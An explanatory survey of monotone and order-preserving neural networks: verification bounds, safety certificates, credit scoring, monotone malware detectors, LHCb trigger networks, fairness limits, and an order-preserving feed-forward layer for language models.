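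Defenders of built-in constraints reply that a true constraint acts as regularisation, keeping a model from fitting noise. One version of this claim has a simple proof for squared error. Non-decreasing sequences form a convex set, and projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any member of the set. So if the true values are non-decreasing, replacing noisy estimates with the nearest non-decreasing sequence can't increase the total squared error.

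For example, suppose the true values at two doses are 2 and 3, and the estimates are 3.5 and 2.5. The squared error is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Projection replaces both estimates with 3, and the error falls to 1 because the true values do increase with dose, as the constraint requires. But if the true values are 3 and 2, and the estimates are exactly right, projection changes both to 2.5 and creates a squared error of 0.5.

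Krasnov and colleagues compared MKAN with an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network on random polynomials that were monotone by design. With two inputs, the median squared error was 0.02 for the unconstrained network and 0.01 for MKAN. With four inputs it was 105.12 against 0.01, and with six it was 16,063 against 0.05. These differences exaggerate the benefit of MKAN. The true values always lay between 0 and 1, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would have had a squared error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network must have produced outputs far outside that range, and clipping them to it would have removed most of the error.

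An experiment with artificial images shows a trade-off. Each image contained an elliptical spot, and increasing the spot's width, height or brightness never made a pixel darker. Networks had to compress each image into three numbers and then reconstruct it. MKAN's reconstruction error was about twice that of the unconstrained network (12.1 against 5.8), but the sum of its three numbers followed the sum of the three true factors more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.49. This measure somewhat favours MKAN, because an unconstrained network that learned brightness correctly but with the sign reversed would score lower.

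Krasnov and colleagues used real data to test how many outputs a monotone network needs to match an unconstrained one when a separate program classifies the examples from those outputs. Their theorem allows for up to twice as many. On handwritten digits and measurements of dry beans, the monotone network needed more outputs, but fewer than twice as many. On telescope data, it did better than the unconstrained network with the same number.

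The evidence supports a limited version of the regularisation argument. A true constraint usually reduces accuracy only slightly when data are plentiful, and it can help when a flexible model would otherwise behave erratically. The evidence does not show that constraints reliably improve accuracy on small data sets. In Koklev's study, accuracy fell most on smaller data sets, but these also had more constraints, so the effects of data set size and number of constraints are hard to separate.

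### Training, running and freedom of design

Most networks with built-in constraints train with ordinary gradient descent and need no further steps. Sartor and colleagues saw no slowdown in practice, even though their layers involve a second matrix multiplication. The penalty-and-check procedure may require training and verifying several networks before one passes. However, building the property in isn't always faster, since deep lattice networks are slow to train.

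Once a checked network has passed, it runs at the normal speed for its size. Runje and Shankaranarayana's networks were smaller than the checked ones, with 2,317 parameters compared with 23,112 for COMPAS, 1,101 compared with 8,492 for the blog data, and 177 compared with 8,502 for loan defaults. Part of this difference probably comes from the search for good settings, since nobody looked for the smallest network that would pass the check. COMET's corrections, by contrast, require a solver for every prediction.

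Checking afterwards should leave the designer free to use any architecture. Runje and Shankaranarayana object that the 2020 methods work only with ReLU, but the penalty-and-check method can also approximate other activations, and newer verifiers use bounding methods designed for general activations. In practice, though, the network must be small enough to verify. A built-in design restricts the layers but not their number, because its proof doesn't get harder as the network grows.

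### When the rule changes

A lender might discover after deployment that a regulator wants the score to be monotone in another input. What the lender has to do depends on how it obtained the first guarantee:

| Change | Built-in design | Checked network | Envelope around a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new input needs a constraint | Change the design and retrain | Check for the new rule, and retrain if it fails | Include the input in the search |
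| A constraint no longer applies | Retrain to remove it | Keep the network, or retrain for a better fit | Leave the input out of the search |
| New training data arrive | Retrain | Retrain and check again | Retrain |
| Inputs go beyond the old range | Usually nothing | Check the wider range | Search the wider range |

The envelope is the most flexible option because the lender can change the rule without modifying the network. A built-in design is most convenient when the rule stays the same and the data change. A team that retrains a model every night can release each version without running a solver, whereas a model that is checked after training can fail the check on any night.

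A lender can also combine the two approaches. If a model has built-in constraints on income and debt, a verifier can test whether it also satisfies a new rule. Counterexamples are useful even if the lender plans to build the rule in, because they show where an unconstrained model violates it. These violations may be noise, but they may also show that the rule is wrong, which the lender would not see with a constrained model.

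### Mixed-monotone networks

Monotonicity lets us do some other checks with very little computation. If a function is monotonically increasing in every input, its lowest value over a box of inputs is at the lowest corner and its highest value is at the opposite corner. So two evaluations give the exact limits of the output, however large the network is. For example, to prove that no applicant within certain limits can score above 0.9, we only need to compute the score at the top corner.

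Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this idea to functions that rise in some places and fall in others. Their network is the difference of two monotone networks,

$$\Phi(x)=\Phi_+(x)-\Phi_-(x),$$

both with non-negative weights. If every input lies between a lower corner $l$ and an upper corner $u$, then

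$$\Phi_+(l)-\Phi_-(u)\;\le\;\Phi(x)\;\le\;\Phi_+(u)-\Phi_-(l).$$

The lower limit combines the smallest value of the first network with the largest value of the second, and the upper limit does the reverse. Computing both takes one forward pass at each corner. The limits are always valid but can be loose, because $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$ may not take these extreme values at the same input.

Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x)=1-|x-1|$ on the interval from 0 to 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. There are many ways to write it as a difference of monotone functions, including these two:

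| $\Phi_+(x)$ | $\Phi_-(x)$ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2\max(x-1,0)$ | $0-2=-2$ | $2-0=2$ | 4 |
| $\min(x,1)$ | $\max(x-1,0)$ | $0-1=-1$ | $1-0=1$ | 2 |

Both differences equal $f$ everywhere, but the second gives limits half as wide. It avoids the extra rise in the first, where $\Phi_+$ keeps rising after $x=1$ and $\Phi_-$ has to rise twice as fast to cancel it.

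No other choice can do better than a width of 2. Between any two points, the change in $f$ is at most the rise in $\Phi_+$ plus the rise in $\Phi_-$. If we add up these changes along a path of rising inputs, the total can't exceed the width of the enclosure, which is the interval between the two limits:

$$\bigl[\Phi_+(u)-\Phi_+(l)\bigr]+\bigl[\Phi_-(u)-\Phi_-(l)\bigr].$$

The function climbs by 1 and falls by 1, so the width must be at least 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove the same lower bound for several inputs, using the path with the largest total change, and show that some pair of monotone functions always achieves it. If $\nu(x)$ is the total change from the lower corner up to $x$, the best pair is

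$$\Phi_+=\frac{\nu+f}{2},\qquad \Phi_-=\frac{\nu-f}{2}.$$

In the example $\nu(x)=x$, and the formulas give the second row of the table.

Even the best pair gives limits wider than the true output range here, which is 0 to 1. If the interval is split at $x=1$, the second pair gives the exact limits, 0 and 1, on each half. A verifier can therefore still use branch and bound when two passes aren't enough.

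To make the limits tight, Fingerhut and colleagues add to the training loss the width of the enclosure around each training example, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. On a test function with one input, the enclosures were 82% wider than the sampled range of outputs when $\beta=0$ and 0.4% wider when $\beta=0.05$. Enclosures can be this close to the true range only if the function hardly changes direction within them, so this result gives little evidence of how tight they are on intervals that contain a peak.

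A penalty that is too large flattens the function. At $\beta=1$, the share of variation the network explained fell from 98.5% to 93.9% on the test function, and from 99.99% to 86.5% on a simulation of water tanks.

The researchers also compared their enclosures with the bounds from α-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN uses before it splits a problem into cases. For networks with eight layers, the new enclosures were 5.1% wider on average but took 0.21 milliseconds instead of 4.3 seconds. The relative width varied by about eight percentage points between training runs, so the average is only a rough guide. Depth also affected how tight the enclosures were. With four layers they were 16% wider than α-CROWN's, and in a separate test with two layers they were almost six times as wide as the sampled range.

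Interval bound propagation, a much simpler method, gives exactly the same limits on these networks. It passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer. On an ordinary network its limits tend to be loose because it combines worst cases that can't occur together, but in a monotone network all the worst cases occur at the same corner. The two-pass method is about ten times faster, but the tight limits come from the architecture and the training.

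Fingerhut and colleagues write that their approach doesn't sacrifice accuracy, and the explained variation was never more than 1.1 percentage points below that of an unconstrained network. But on the one-input function with four layers, it fell from 99.98% to 98.95%, so the unexplained part grew about fiftyfold. That could be a serious loss for an application that needs high precision.

A mixed-monotone network doesn't have to be monotone in any input. We can make it monotone in a chosen input by removing that input from $\Phi_-$, and we can still compute limits on its output quickly. This would give a lender both a built-in guarantee that the score is monotone in income and a quick way to check the range of scores.

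### Safety certificates for monotone systems

In the last example, the goal was to verify the network itself. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, instead use a monotone network as a proof that another system, such as a road network or a power grid, never enters an unsafe state. The system moves from state $x$ to state $f(x,u)$ at each step, where $u$ is a disturbance or a control signal.

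A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that provides such a proof. In its simplest form it needs three numbers $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$ such that:

1. $B(x)\le\gamma$ for every starting state.
2. $B(x)\ge\eta$ for every unsafe state.
3. If $B(x)\le\delta$, then $B(f(x,u))\le\delta$ for every possible disturbance.

The system starts with $B$ at or below $\delta$, and no step can take it above $\delta$, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The third condition is hard to check because it covers infinitely many states. The usual methods either need a model of the system or sample the states so densely that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

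Alavi and colleagues assume that the system is monotone, so higher states and disturbances never lead to a lower next state. They also assume that if a state is unsafe, any state that is at least as high in every component is unsafe too. Traffic congestion fits this description, because adding cars to an overcrowded road doesn't make it safe. Under these assumptions, they prove that a system is safe under every disturbance if and only if a monotone barrier certificate exists. The search for a certificate can therefore be restricted to monotone functions without excluding any safe system.

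The proof of the "only if" part constructs a certificate $B$ that is low on a certain set of states and high elsewhere. The set contains every state the system can reach and every state below a reachable one. $B$ is monotone because any state below a member of the set is also a member. The system can't leave the set, because a state below a reachable one must move to a state below another reachable one. The set contains no unsafe state, since otherwise a reachable state above it would be unsafe.

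Monotonicity then reduces the third condition to a finite number of checks. We divide the possible states into boxes. If $B$ is above $\delta$ at the lowest corner of a box, it is above $\delta$ throughout, and the condition doesn't apply there. Otherwise, we simulate one step from the highest corner with the largest disturbance. If $B$ is at most $\delta$ after that step, it is also at most $\delta$ after one step from any other state in the box.

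In a small water tank example, one simulated step is enough to prove that the tank never becomes unsafe. Suppose the tank holds up to 5 litres. Each minute, half the water drains away and $u$ litres flow in, with $u$ at most 1, so a level of $x$ becomes $0.5x+u$. The tank starts with at most 1 litre, and 4 litres or more is unsafe. Let $B(x)=x$, $\gamma=1$, $\delta=2.4$ and $\eta=4$, and use two boxes, from 0 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 5. In the first box, the highest next level is $1.25+1=2.25$, which is below 2.4. In the second, even the lowest level is above 2.4, so there is nothing to check.

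For larger systems, Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network to serve as $B$, with a loss that adds up the violations at the corners. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the network is a valid certificate. Training may never reach zero, but that doesn't show that the system is unsafe. When training fails, the algorithm divides the boxes further or looks several steps ahead.

The largest example was a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, with connections taken from a model of a power grid. The method trained a controller and a certificate together in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator queries. It also certified a 1,000-state model of motorway traffic in about nine minutes, using 151,001 queries. Two existing methods failed on these large systems, and they also failed on a simpler population model once it had three dimensions. Neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly shows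 how valuable that assumption is.

The benchmarks also suit the design of the network. In each of the large examples, a state is unsafe when any one of its components exceeds a threshold, and the network is built to compute the largest component. Alavi and colleagues tried an ordinary network with non-negative weights and a classical min-max network on two examples, and neither produced a certificate within 12 hours on either. Unsafe regions with a more complicated shape could be harder. Even a traffic model with two states needed 103,000 boxes when the method looked only one step ahead.

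The certificate depends on the assumption that the system itself is monotone, which the method doesn't verify. It relies instead on prior knowledge, for instance of how traffic flows. If raising one state variable can lower another, a box may contain a state whose next step is worse than the one from the highest corner, so the corner checks prove nothing. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the interactions that raise a variable from those that lower it. But this requires knowing those interactions, and it can produce loose limits, as it does for $1-|x-1|$.

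## Who relies on the guarantee, and what does it leave unprotected?

Lenders, Microsoft's antivirus team and physicists at CERN have adopted monotone models for different reasons. A lender has to explain a score to the person it affects. An antivirus program faces attackers who change their files until the score drops. Physicists want to keep unusual events that no training set could contain. Monotonicity helps with all of these problems, but it only guarantees the direction in which a score moves when inputs rise, so a monotone model can still treat people unfairly or miss something important.

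### Credit scores and the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. An applicant can use these to spot an error, challenge discrimination or try to improve. Suppose the lender's reason is a high credit card balance. If the model isn't monotone in that balance, the applicant could pay part of it off and get a worse score. Monotonicity rules this out as long as the other inputs stay the same. It doesn't ensure that paying off the balance helps, because the score may not change as the balance falls, and it doesn't determine which inputs the lender should name as reasons.

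Wang and Gupta found a fault of this kind in a model trained on records of Taiwanese credit card users. The model was unconstrained and had two inputs, marital status and months overdue. It predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months late than among people two or three months late. Only 122 training examples were three or more months late, so the model was fitting noise. A monotonicity constraint removed the dip, and test accuracy went from 81.55% to 81.60%.

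In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Yew Lee Tan explains that US regulators expect a bank's risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and that monotonicity is a standard way to meet this expectation. A bank's own validation team would reject a scorecard in which using more of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. But regulators do not demand monotonicity itself, and no regulation requires a score to be monotone in every raw input. Banks usually apply the constraint only to summary features.

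A risk score that is monotone in a summary feature may not be monotone in the raw inputs, because the summary can fall as a raw input rises. Suppose a borrower's balances over three months were 100, 200 and 300, and the feature is the increase since the first month, which is 200. If the first balance had been 250, the feature would be 50. A score that rises with this feature would then be lower, even though the borrower had owed more.

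Tan studied models that are monotone in every month's balance or other exposure $x_t$. The main model reads the history in order and keeps two running numbers:

$$e_t=\alpha e_{t-1}+g_1(x_t),\qquad m_t=\max\bigl(m_{t-1},\,g_2(x_t)\bigr).$$

Because $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, older exposures count for less in the sum $e_t$, while $m_t$ records the worst exposure so far. Training sets $\alpha$ and the non-decreasing functions $g_1$ and $g_2$. A monotone network then turns the final values of $e_t$ and $m_t$ into a risk score. Since no step turns an increase into a decrease, raising any past exposure can't lower the score.

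The experiments used artificial histories in which the true risk was monotone. Even so, unconstrained recurrent networks violated monotonicity on 10% to 41% of random test pairs. When Tan included deliberate searches for violations, the rate was about 40%, and training with a penalty reduced it only to about 35%. The monotone model had no violations in 128,724 pairs. Its AUC was never more than 0.0004 below that of the unconstrained recurrent networks, but the constraint was true of these data by design. On real credit data, Koklev measured losses of up to 2.9%.

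Tan argues that this comparison misses the choice lenders face. A lender can already get the full guarantee by computing summaries that never fall when an exposure rises, such as averages and maxima, and feeding them to boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. Learning the summaries instead improved AUC by at most 0.004 over two such systems on the five main types of artificial data.

The learned model also had a blind spot that its guarantee did nothing to prevent. Suppose two borrowers each exceeded a limit twice by the same amount $H$, and their last three months were $(H,H,0)$ and $(H,0,H)$. Lenders often care about consecutive problems, which only the first borrower had. Both histories have the same maximum, and the first borrower's $e$ minus the second's is

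$$(\alpha-1)\bigl(g_1(H)-g_1(0)\bigr)\le0.$$

The model therefore can't rate the first borrower as riskier, whatever its parameters. On data where risk depended on the longest run of high exposures, the model's AUC was 0.806. Adding a counter for the longest run raised the AUC to 0.833, the best possible on those data. The counter never falls when an exposure rises, so the model stayed monotone.

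### Malware that can't hide behind harmless content

Malware detectors usually look for both suspicious and reassuring features in a file. An attacker can get past such a detector by adding harmless content until the reassuring features outweigh the suspicious ones. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector whose suspicion score can't fall when a feature changes from 0 to 1, so a flagged file stays flagged when more features are switched on.

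This is useful only if attackers find it hard to switch features off. Incer and colleagues went through the features of an earlier detector, asked which changes would be cheap for an attacker, and redesigned or dropped features accordingly:

| Feature | Cheap change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Imported library functions | Import functions without using them | 1 if the file imports the function |
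| Signature from a trusted company | Remove the signature | Reversed: 1 if the signature is missing |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Switch to another packer | One feature for all packers: 1 if any is present |
| Number of files opened | Open more files | Separate features for at least 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| Internet addresses contacted | Use other addresses | Dropped |

Incer and colleagues trained boosted trees on scans from the malware service VirusTotal and tested them on later scans, repeating this for five dates between 2013 and 2014. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, an ordinary detector with all 200,000 features caught 74.6% of malware, and a monotone detector with about 100,000 of those features caught 61.9%. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. They didn't test a monotone detector with all the features or an unconstrained one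 with the reduced set, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the constraint and how much from the missing features.

Most of the loss is avoidable if a file counts as malware when either detector flags it. One such combination caught 72.9% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone detector alone caught 55.9%, and an attacker can't hide those files by adding content. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, and attackers could still evade it.

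The guarantee also doesn't stop a detector from going out of date. A monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at that time, but only 44% in June 2014, and its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate also fell, from 68% to 47%.

Microsoft says this research inspired the monotone models it added to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. These logistic regression models use only suspicious features and run alongside the ordinary models. Microsoft reports that they catch less malware overall, as expected, but that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. This is a vendor's figure for its own product. It counts devices rather than evasion attempts, so it doesn't show how often the other models failed because of padding.

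Microsoft's experience is also relevant to Incer and colleagues' assumption that attackers can't get a trusted signature. The LockerGoga ransomware, which attacked industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid certificate, and other attackers have impersonated real businesses to obtain one. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers on a checked list of well-known names, so a certificate in an unfamiliar name wouldn't help an attacker, but one stolen from a listed company would. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates, so a stolen one doesn't help an attacker, but the models also lose useful evidence about legitimate software.

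The constraint also burdens honest developers. If a harmless program sets off a false alarm, its developer can't fix this by adding reassuring content. The developer has to remove whatever looks suspicious or, in Incer and colleagues' version, obtain a trusted signature.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotonicity to a log of what a program does while it runs. New lines in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so antivirus software can act as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold.

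### Keeping rare particle decays at CERN

LHCb is one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bunches of protons cross inside it and produce at least one collision about 30 million times a second, but there is room to store only about 100,000 of these events each second. Software chooses which events to keep in real time, and the rest are permanently lost. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) describes two stages of selection. Graphics processors first reduce the data about twentyfold using partial information, and ordinary processors then examine the remaining events in full.

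One of the main selection programs looks for beauty hadrons, particles that contain a bottom quark. They live for about 1.6 trillionths of a second and travel up to about a centimetre before they decay. Two signs of them are decay products with a lot of momentum at right angles to the beam and tracks that don't point back to the collision. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, required the network's score to be monotone in both.

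Physicists needed the constraint because the training data can't include particles that nobody has discovered, but do include extreme events caused by detector faults and labelled as background. In a simplified version with two inputs, an ordinary network learned from such background to reject candidates that decayed far from the collision with little momentum. It would also have rejected real particles with unusually long lifetimes. Physicists instead want a rule that Nolte and colleagues describe as "outliers are better".

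Across all lifetimes, the monotone models in that simplified version found a few percent fewer decays than the ordinary network. But the share they found stayed nearly constant for lifetimes above a few trillionths of a second, while the ordinary network's share fell for the longest lifetimes. That is a reasonable trade-off for a detector meant to find long-lived particles.

The networks in use add a rising line to a function with a Lipschitz bound. Schulte and colleagues chose bounds of 1.75 and 2.0 for their two networks, low enough that a typical measurement error can't change the score much. In simulations of a decay that was not in the training data, the software kept about 80% of high-momentum signals even at half the planned output rate. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the new networks perform better than the boosted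 trees LHCb used before. These tests all concern known particles. For unknown ones, physicists must rely on the guarantee and on their judgement that such particles would also show high momentum or displacement.

LHCb has since put networks with a Lipschitz bound into the first stage of selection as well, to recognise muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with the bound but without the rising linear term. In simulations, the new networks did better than the simple thresholds they replaced, except for low-momentum muons, where the two were about equal.

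### When the average moves the wrong way

Every feature in Incer and colleagues' detector is constrained, and adding content can only move them all in the same direction. Most credit models leave some inputs unconstrained, so a raise can still lower an applicant's score if it also changes an unconstrained input such as the debt-to-income ratio.

Comparisons between groups raise the same problem. Suppose a foundation scores students for a scholarship and requires that a student from a poor school ($Z=1$) never score lower than an otherwise identical student from a rich school ($Z=0$). The only other input, $X$, is 1 if the student took an advanced course.

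| | Rich school | Poor school |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the course | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score with the course | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share of students who took it | 80% | 20% |

The score satisfies the rule in both rows, but the average is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ for students from rich schools and $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=0.42$ for students from poor ones. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. If poor schools don't offer the course, the rule gives their students little protection.

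Wang and Gupta proved a limit on how large this reversal can be. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the shares of the two groups with the other inputs equal to $x$, and let $C$ be the largest value of $p_0(x)/p_1(x)$. If $f$ is never negative and is monotone in $Z$, then

$$E[f\mid Z=0]\;\le\;C\,E[f\mid Z=1].$$

The proof first replaces each $f(x,0)$ with $f(x,1)$, which is at least as large, and then changes the weights from one group's shares to the other's:

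$$\sum_x f(x,0)\,p_0(x)\;\le\;\sum_x f(x,1)\,\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\,p_1(x)\;\le\;C\sum_x f(x,1)\,p_1(x).$$

In the scholarship example, the ratio is $0.8/0.2=4$ for students who took the course and 0.25 for the others, so $C=4$. The bound is then $0.68\le4\times0.42=1.68$, which is uninformative because scores can't exceed 1. If $C$ were 1.25, the average for poor schools would have to be at least 80% of the average for rich ones. If both groups had the same distribution of $X$, the average for poor schools could not be lower than the average for rich ones.

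Adding inputs to a model can increase $C$ but never reduce it, because more detail makes the groups easier to tell apart. The bound is therefore weakest for models with many inputs, which are common in practice. Wang and Gupta saw a similar pattern in a model that ranks teachers' funding requests, where they required higher scores for poorer schools and for projects that reach more students. They measured the largest amount by which the selection rate of a richer group exceeded that of a poorer one:

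| Inputs | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 percentage points | 0.02 |
| 28 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.26 |

The constraints didn't reduce the model's AUC on test data. But the gaps between groups were below one percentage point even without constraints, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen where groups differ a lot.

With more than two groups, making a score monotone can widen a gap. Wang and Gupta proved that replacing a score with the nearest monotone one can't worsen the comparison between the poorest and richest groups, but it can worsen the comparison between two groups in the middle. In one of their examples, it raised the largest gap from 0.85 to 1.2.

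Equal averages don't guarantee fair treatment of individuals either. In another of their examples, a sports team accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women have the same distribution of heights and the cutoff is the median, the team accepts half of each. Yet a man and a woman of the same height get opposite decisions. An organisation that cares about both averages and individuals has to check each separately.

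### Wrong rules, proxies and biased labels

A model obeys a built-in constraint even if the real relationship does not. For example, LHCb recognises electrons partly by the energy a particle leaves in the detector divided by its momentum. This ratio should be close to 1 for an electron and is much lower for most other particles. Someone who had seen mainly low values might require the electron score to rise with the ratio, but a ratio far above 1 is not better evidence of an electron than a ratio of 1.

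Suppose the true probability of an electron is 0.1 at a ratio of 0.3, 0.9 at 1.0 and 0.3 at 1.6. With equal numbers of examples at each value, the best monotone fit by squared error is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. At 1.0, the most important value, the fit gives 0.6 instead of 0.9, an error that a comparison with an unconstrained model would reveal. A single-peak constraint would suit this input better.

A correct constraint on one input can also fail because another input carries the same information. A scholarship model might add 0.02 points for attending a poor school and subtract 0.10 for living in a postcode where most of that school's students live. The model satisfies the constraint, but most of the students the constraint was meant to help lose points. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that the method is fully effective only if people identify and constrain all the relevant inputs. A postcode has no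 natural order to constrain, so the remedy may be to remove it or replace it with something measurable, such as local income.

Constraints can partly correct for biased labels. Wang and Gupta give an artificial example in which a model learns to score job applications from past decisions that discriminated against older candidates. An unconstrained model gives the most experienced candidates lower scores, and a monotonicity constraint on experience prevents this. However, if past reviewers deducted ten points from every applicant in some group, scores would still rise with experience within that group, so the constraint would leave the deduction in place. Tests may not reveal this bias because the test labels contain it too, and measured accuracy may even drop when a constraint makes the model fairer.

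Incer and colleagues' labels have a similar weakness. They counted a file as malicious if at least four antivirus products had flagged it, so a detector trained on those labels learns to treat malware that the industry missed as harmless.

### Inputs that people can change

People who know that a score is monotone know which way to change their inputs to improve it. If a lender doesn't verify income, a credit model that is monotone in income will never penalise applicants for exaggerating it. Incer and colleagues' detector is safe from padding only because they chose features that an attacker can't easily change to their advantage. A lender who wants similar protection has to verify the inputs that applicants would like to raise.

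A Lipschitz bound, which limits the effect of measurement errors, also limits what someone can gain from a small exaggeration, but not from a large one.

Attackers may also plant misleading examples in a detector's training data. The trained detector would still be monotone, but it might give the attacker's files low scores from the start. Incer and colleagues do not analyze such attacks. They also accept that a determined attacker can rewrite malware to do without a suspicious function, and aim only to make evasion harder.

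### Beyond the range of the training data

A monotone model's output never moves in the wrong direction, even where the model has no data, whereas an ordinary network's output often does. In a test with one input, Nolte and colleagues' unconstrained networks behaved erratically outside the training range, while the output of their monotone networks never fell. But a monotone model's output can still go flat there.

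Tan showed what this means for a lender in a crisis. He trained models on ordinary histories, then multiplied every exposure in the test data by eight and left the outcomes unchanged. All the models in the table are monotone, and the boosted trees and the network in the last row use the same hand-picked summaries:

| Model | AUC, usual data | AUC, exposures × 8 | Tied scores, exposures × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
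| Boosted trees | 0.852 | 0.790 | 59% |
| Learned running numbers | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.1% |
| Network with hand-picked summaries | 0.851 | 0.848 | 13% |

Trees have no splits beyond the largest values they were trained on, so they give many extreme cases the same score. Almost a quarter of the borrowers got the highest score the trees could produce, so the lender could not rank them. The network did best because averages and maxima grow in proportion to the exposures, so borrowers' summaries keep their relative sizes.

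Tan notes that lenders commonly cap such inputs and flag unusual populations for review before using the scores, so the result matters more for stress tests than for everyday decisions. Schulte and colleagues also clip inputs that lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. At LHCb this does little harm, because the software only has to decide whether to keep an event. A candidate beyond the limit gets the same score as one at the limit, and the constraint ensures that this score is at least as high as the score for a less extreme value.

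## Can a language model be made monotone?

So far, researchers have made only part of a language model monotone. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) changed one kind of layer in a small model so that the layer preserves order along chosen directions. The changed model withstood a word-replacement attack much better than ordinary versions. But the model as a whole is not monotone, and the experiment doesn't show whether the constraint removed a weakness or only made it harder to find. A more basic obstacle is that texts, unlike incomes and debts, have no natural order.

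### Which of two texts is "more"?

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a vocabulary list, but the numbers are only labels, so a higher one doesn't mean more of anything. A model that takes a sequence as input can still be monotone if the entries are amounts. The risk model in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, for example, takes in a whole history of balances and is monotone in every entry.

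Words can be ordered by how specific or strong they are, but the effect of replacing one with another depends on the rest of the sentence. "She owns a dog" implies "She owns an animal". Negation reverses the implication, so "She doesn't own an animal" implies "She doesn't own a dog". Some sentence contexts preserve the order of the words we put into them, and others reverse it. Logicians also call this property monotonicity, and *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) studies it. Ordering texts by length doesn't work either, because an extra sentence can add a safety instruction or cancel the one before it.

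Narrower orders work for pairs of texts that people write or select for the purpose. One such order ranks texts by how much evidence they give for an outcome. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses 96 items to test whether a model's probability estimates keep moving in the right direction as evidence builds over four steps. Estimates from five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. The same models rarely broke a simpler rule, that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Newer models may do better, and some of the reversals may be random, since the models' answers vary from run to run.

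Other researchers order questions or claims:

- *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions that take two steps to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. A model should be at least as confident once someone tells it who the director is.
- *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed and words the claim more strongly. A program that scores how well evidence supports a claim should then give a lower score, and the paper counts a tie as a violation.

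Such pairs are enough for a test or a training penalty, but they leave almost all texts unranked. A built-in guarantee needs an order that the model can compute for any input.

### What attention and feed-forward layers do

Cooper and colleagues look for that order inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its internal state $h$, and updates these states through a series of layers that alternate between two kinds.

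An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weighted average of numbers derived from the states at other positions, with weights that depend on those states. For example, in "the drug is not safe", attention can bring information about "not" to the position of "safe". A feed-forward layer is a small neural network that processes each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their result to the existing state, and normalisation steps rescale the states to a standard size.

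Attention isn't monotone, because increasing one position's weight reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose a layer averages the values 10 and 2 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 9.2. If the lower value rises to 4 and its weight rises to 0.3, the average falls to 8.2, although neither value fell.

Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave attention unconstrained. A language model has to handle negations and exceptions, and attention can do so by linking the words involved. The researchers suspect that feed-forward layers make models fragile because these layers can also cancel a feature without any basis in the text. They aim to let attention reverse a meaning but prevent feed-forward layers from doing so.

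### A feed-forward layer that preserves order

The design starts with a fixed matrix $A$. Each of its $p$ rows computes one weighted sum of the internal state, which should measure one chosen meaning, such as the severity of a risk or the strictness of an instruction. The list of these readings is $Ah$, and a state $h'$ counts as at least as strong as $h$ if $Ah\le Ah'$ in every entry. Each feed-forward layer then computes

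$$F(h)=h+A^{\dagger}g(Ah),\qquad AA^{\dagger}=I.$$

Here $g$ is a small network with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation, so it is monotone. The matrix $A^{\dagger}$ converts the output of $g$ into a change in the state. The condition $AA^{\dagger}=I$ ensures that this change adds exactly $g(Ah)$ to the readings. A suitable $A^{\dagger}$ exists if no row of $A$ is a linear combination of the others.

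The proof takes two lines. If $Ah\le Ah'$, then $g(Ah)\le g(Ah')$ because $g$ is monotone, and therefore

$$AF(h)=Ah+g(Ah)\;\le\;Ah'+g(Ah')=AF(h').$$

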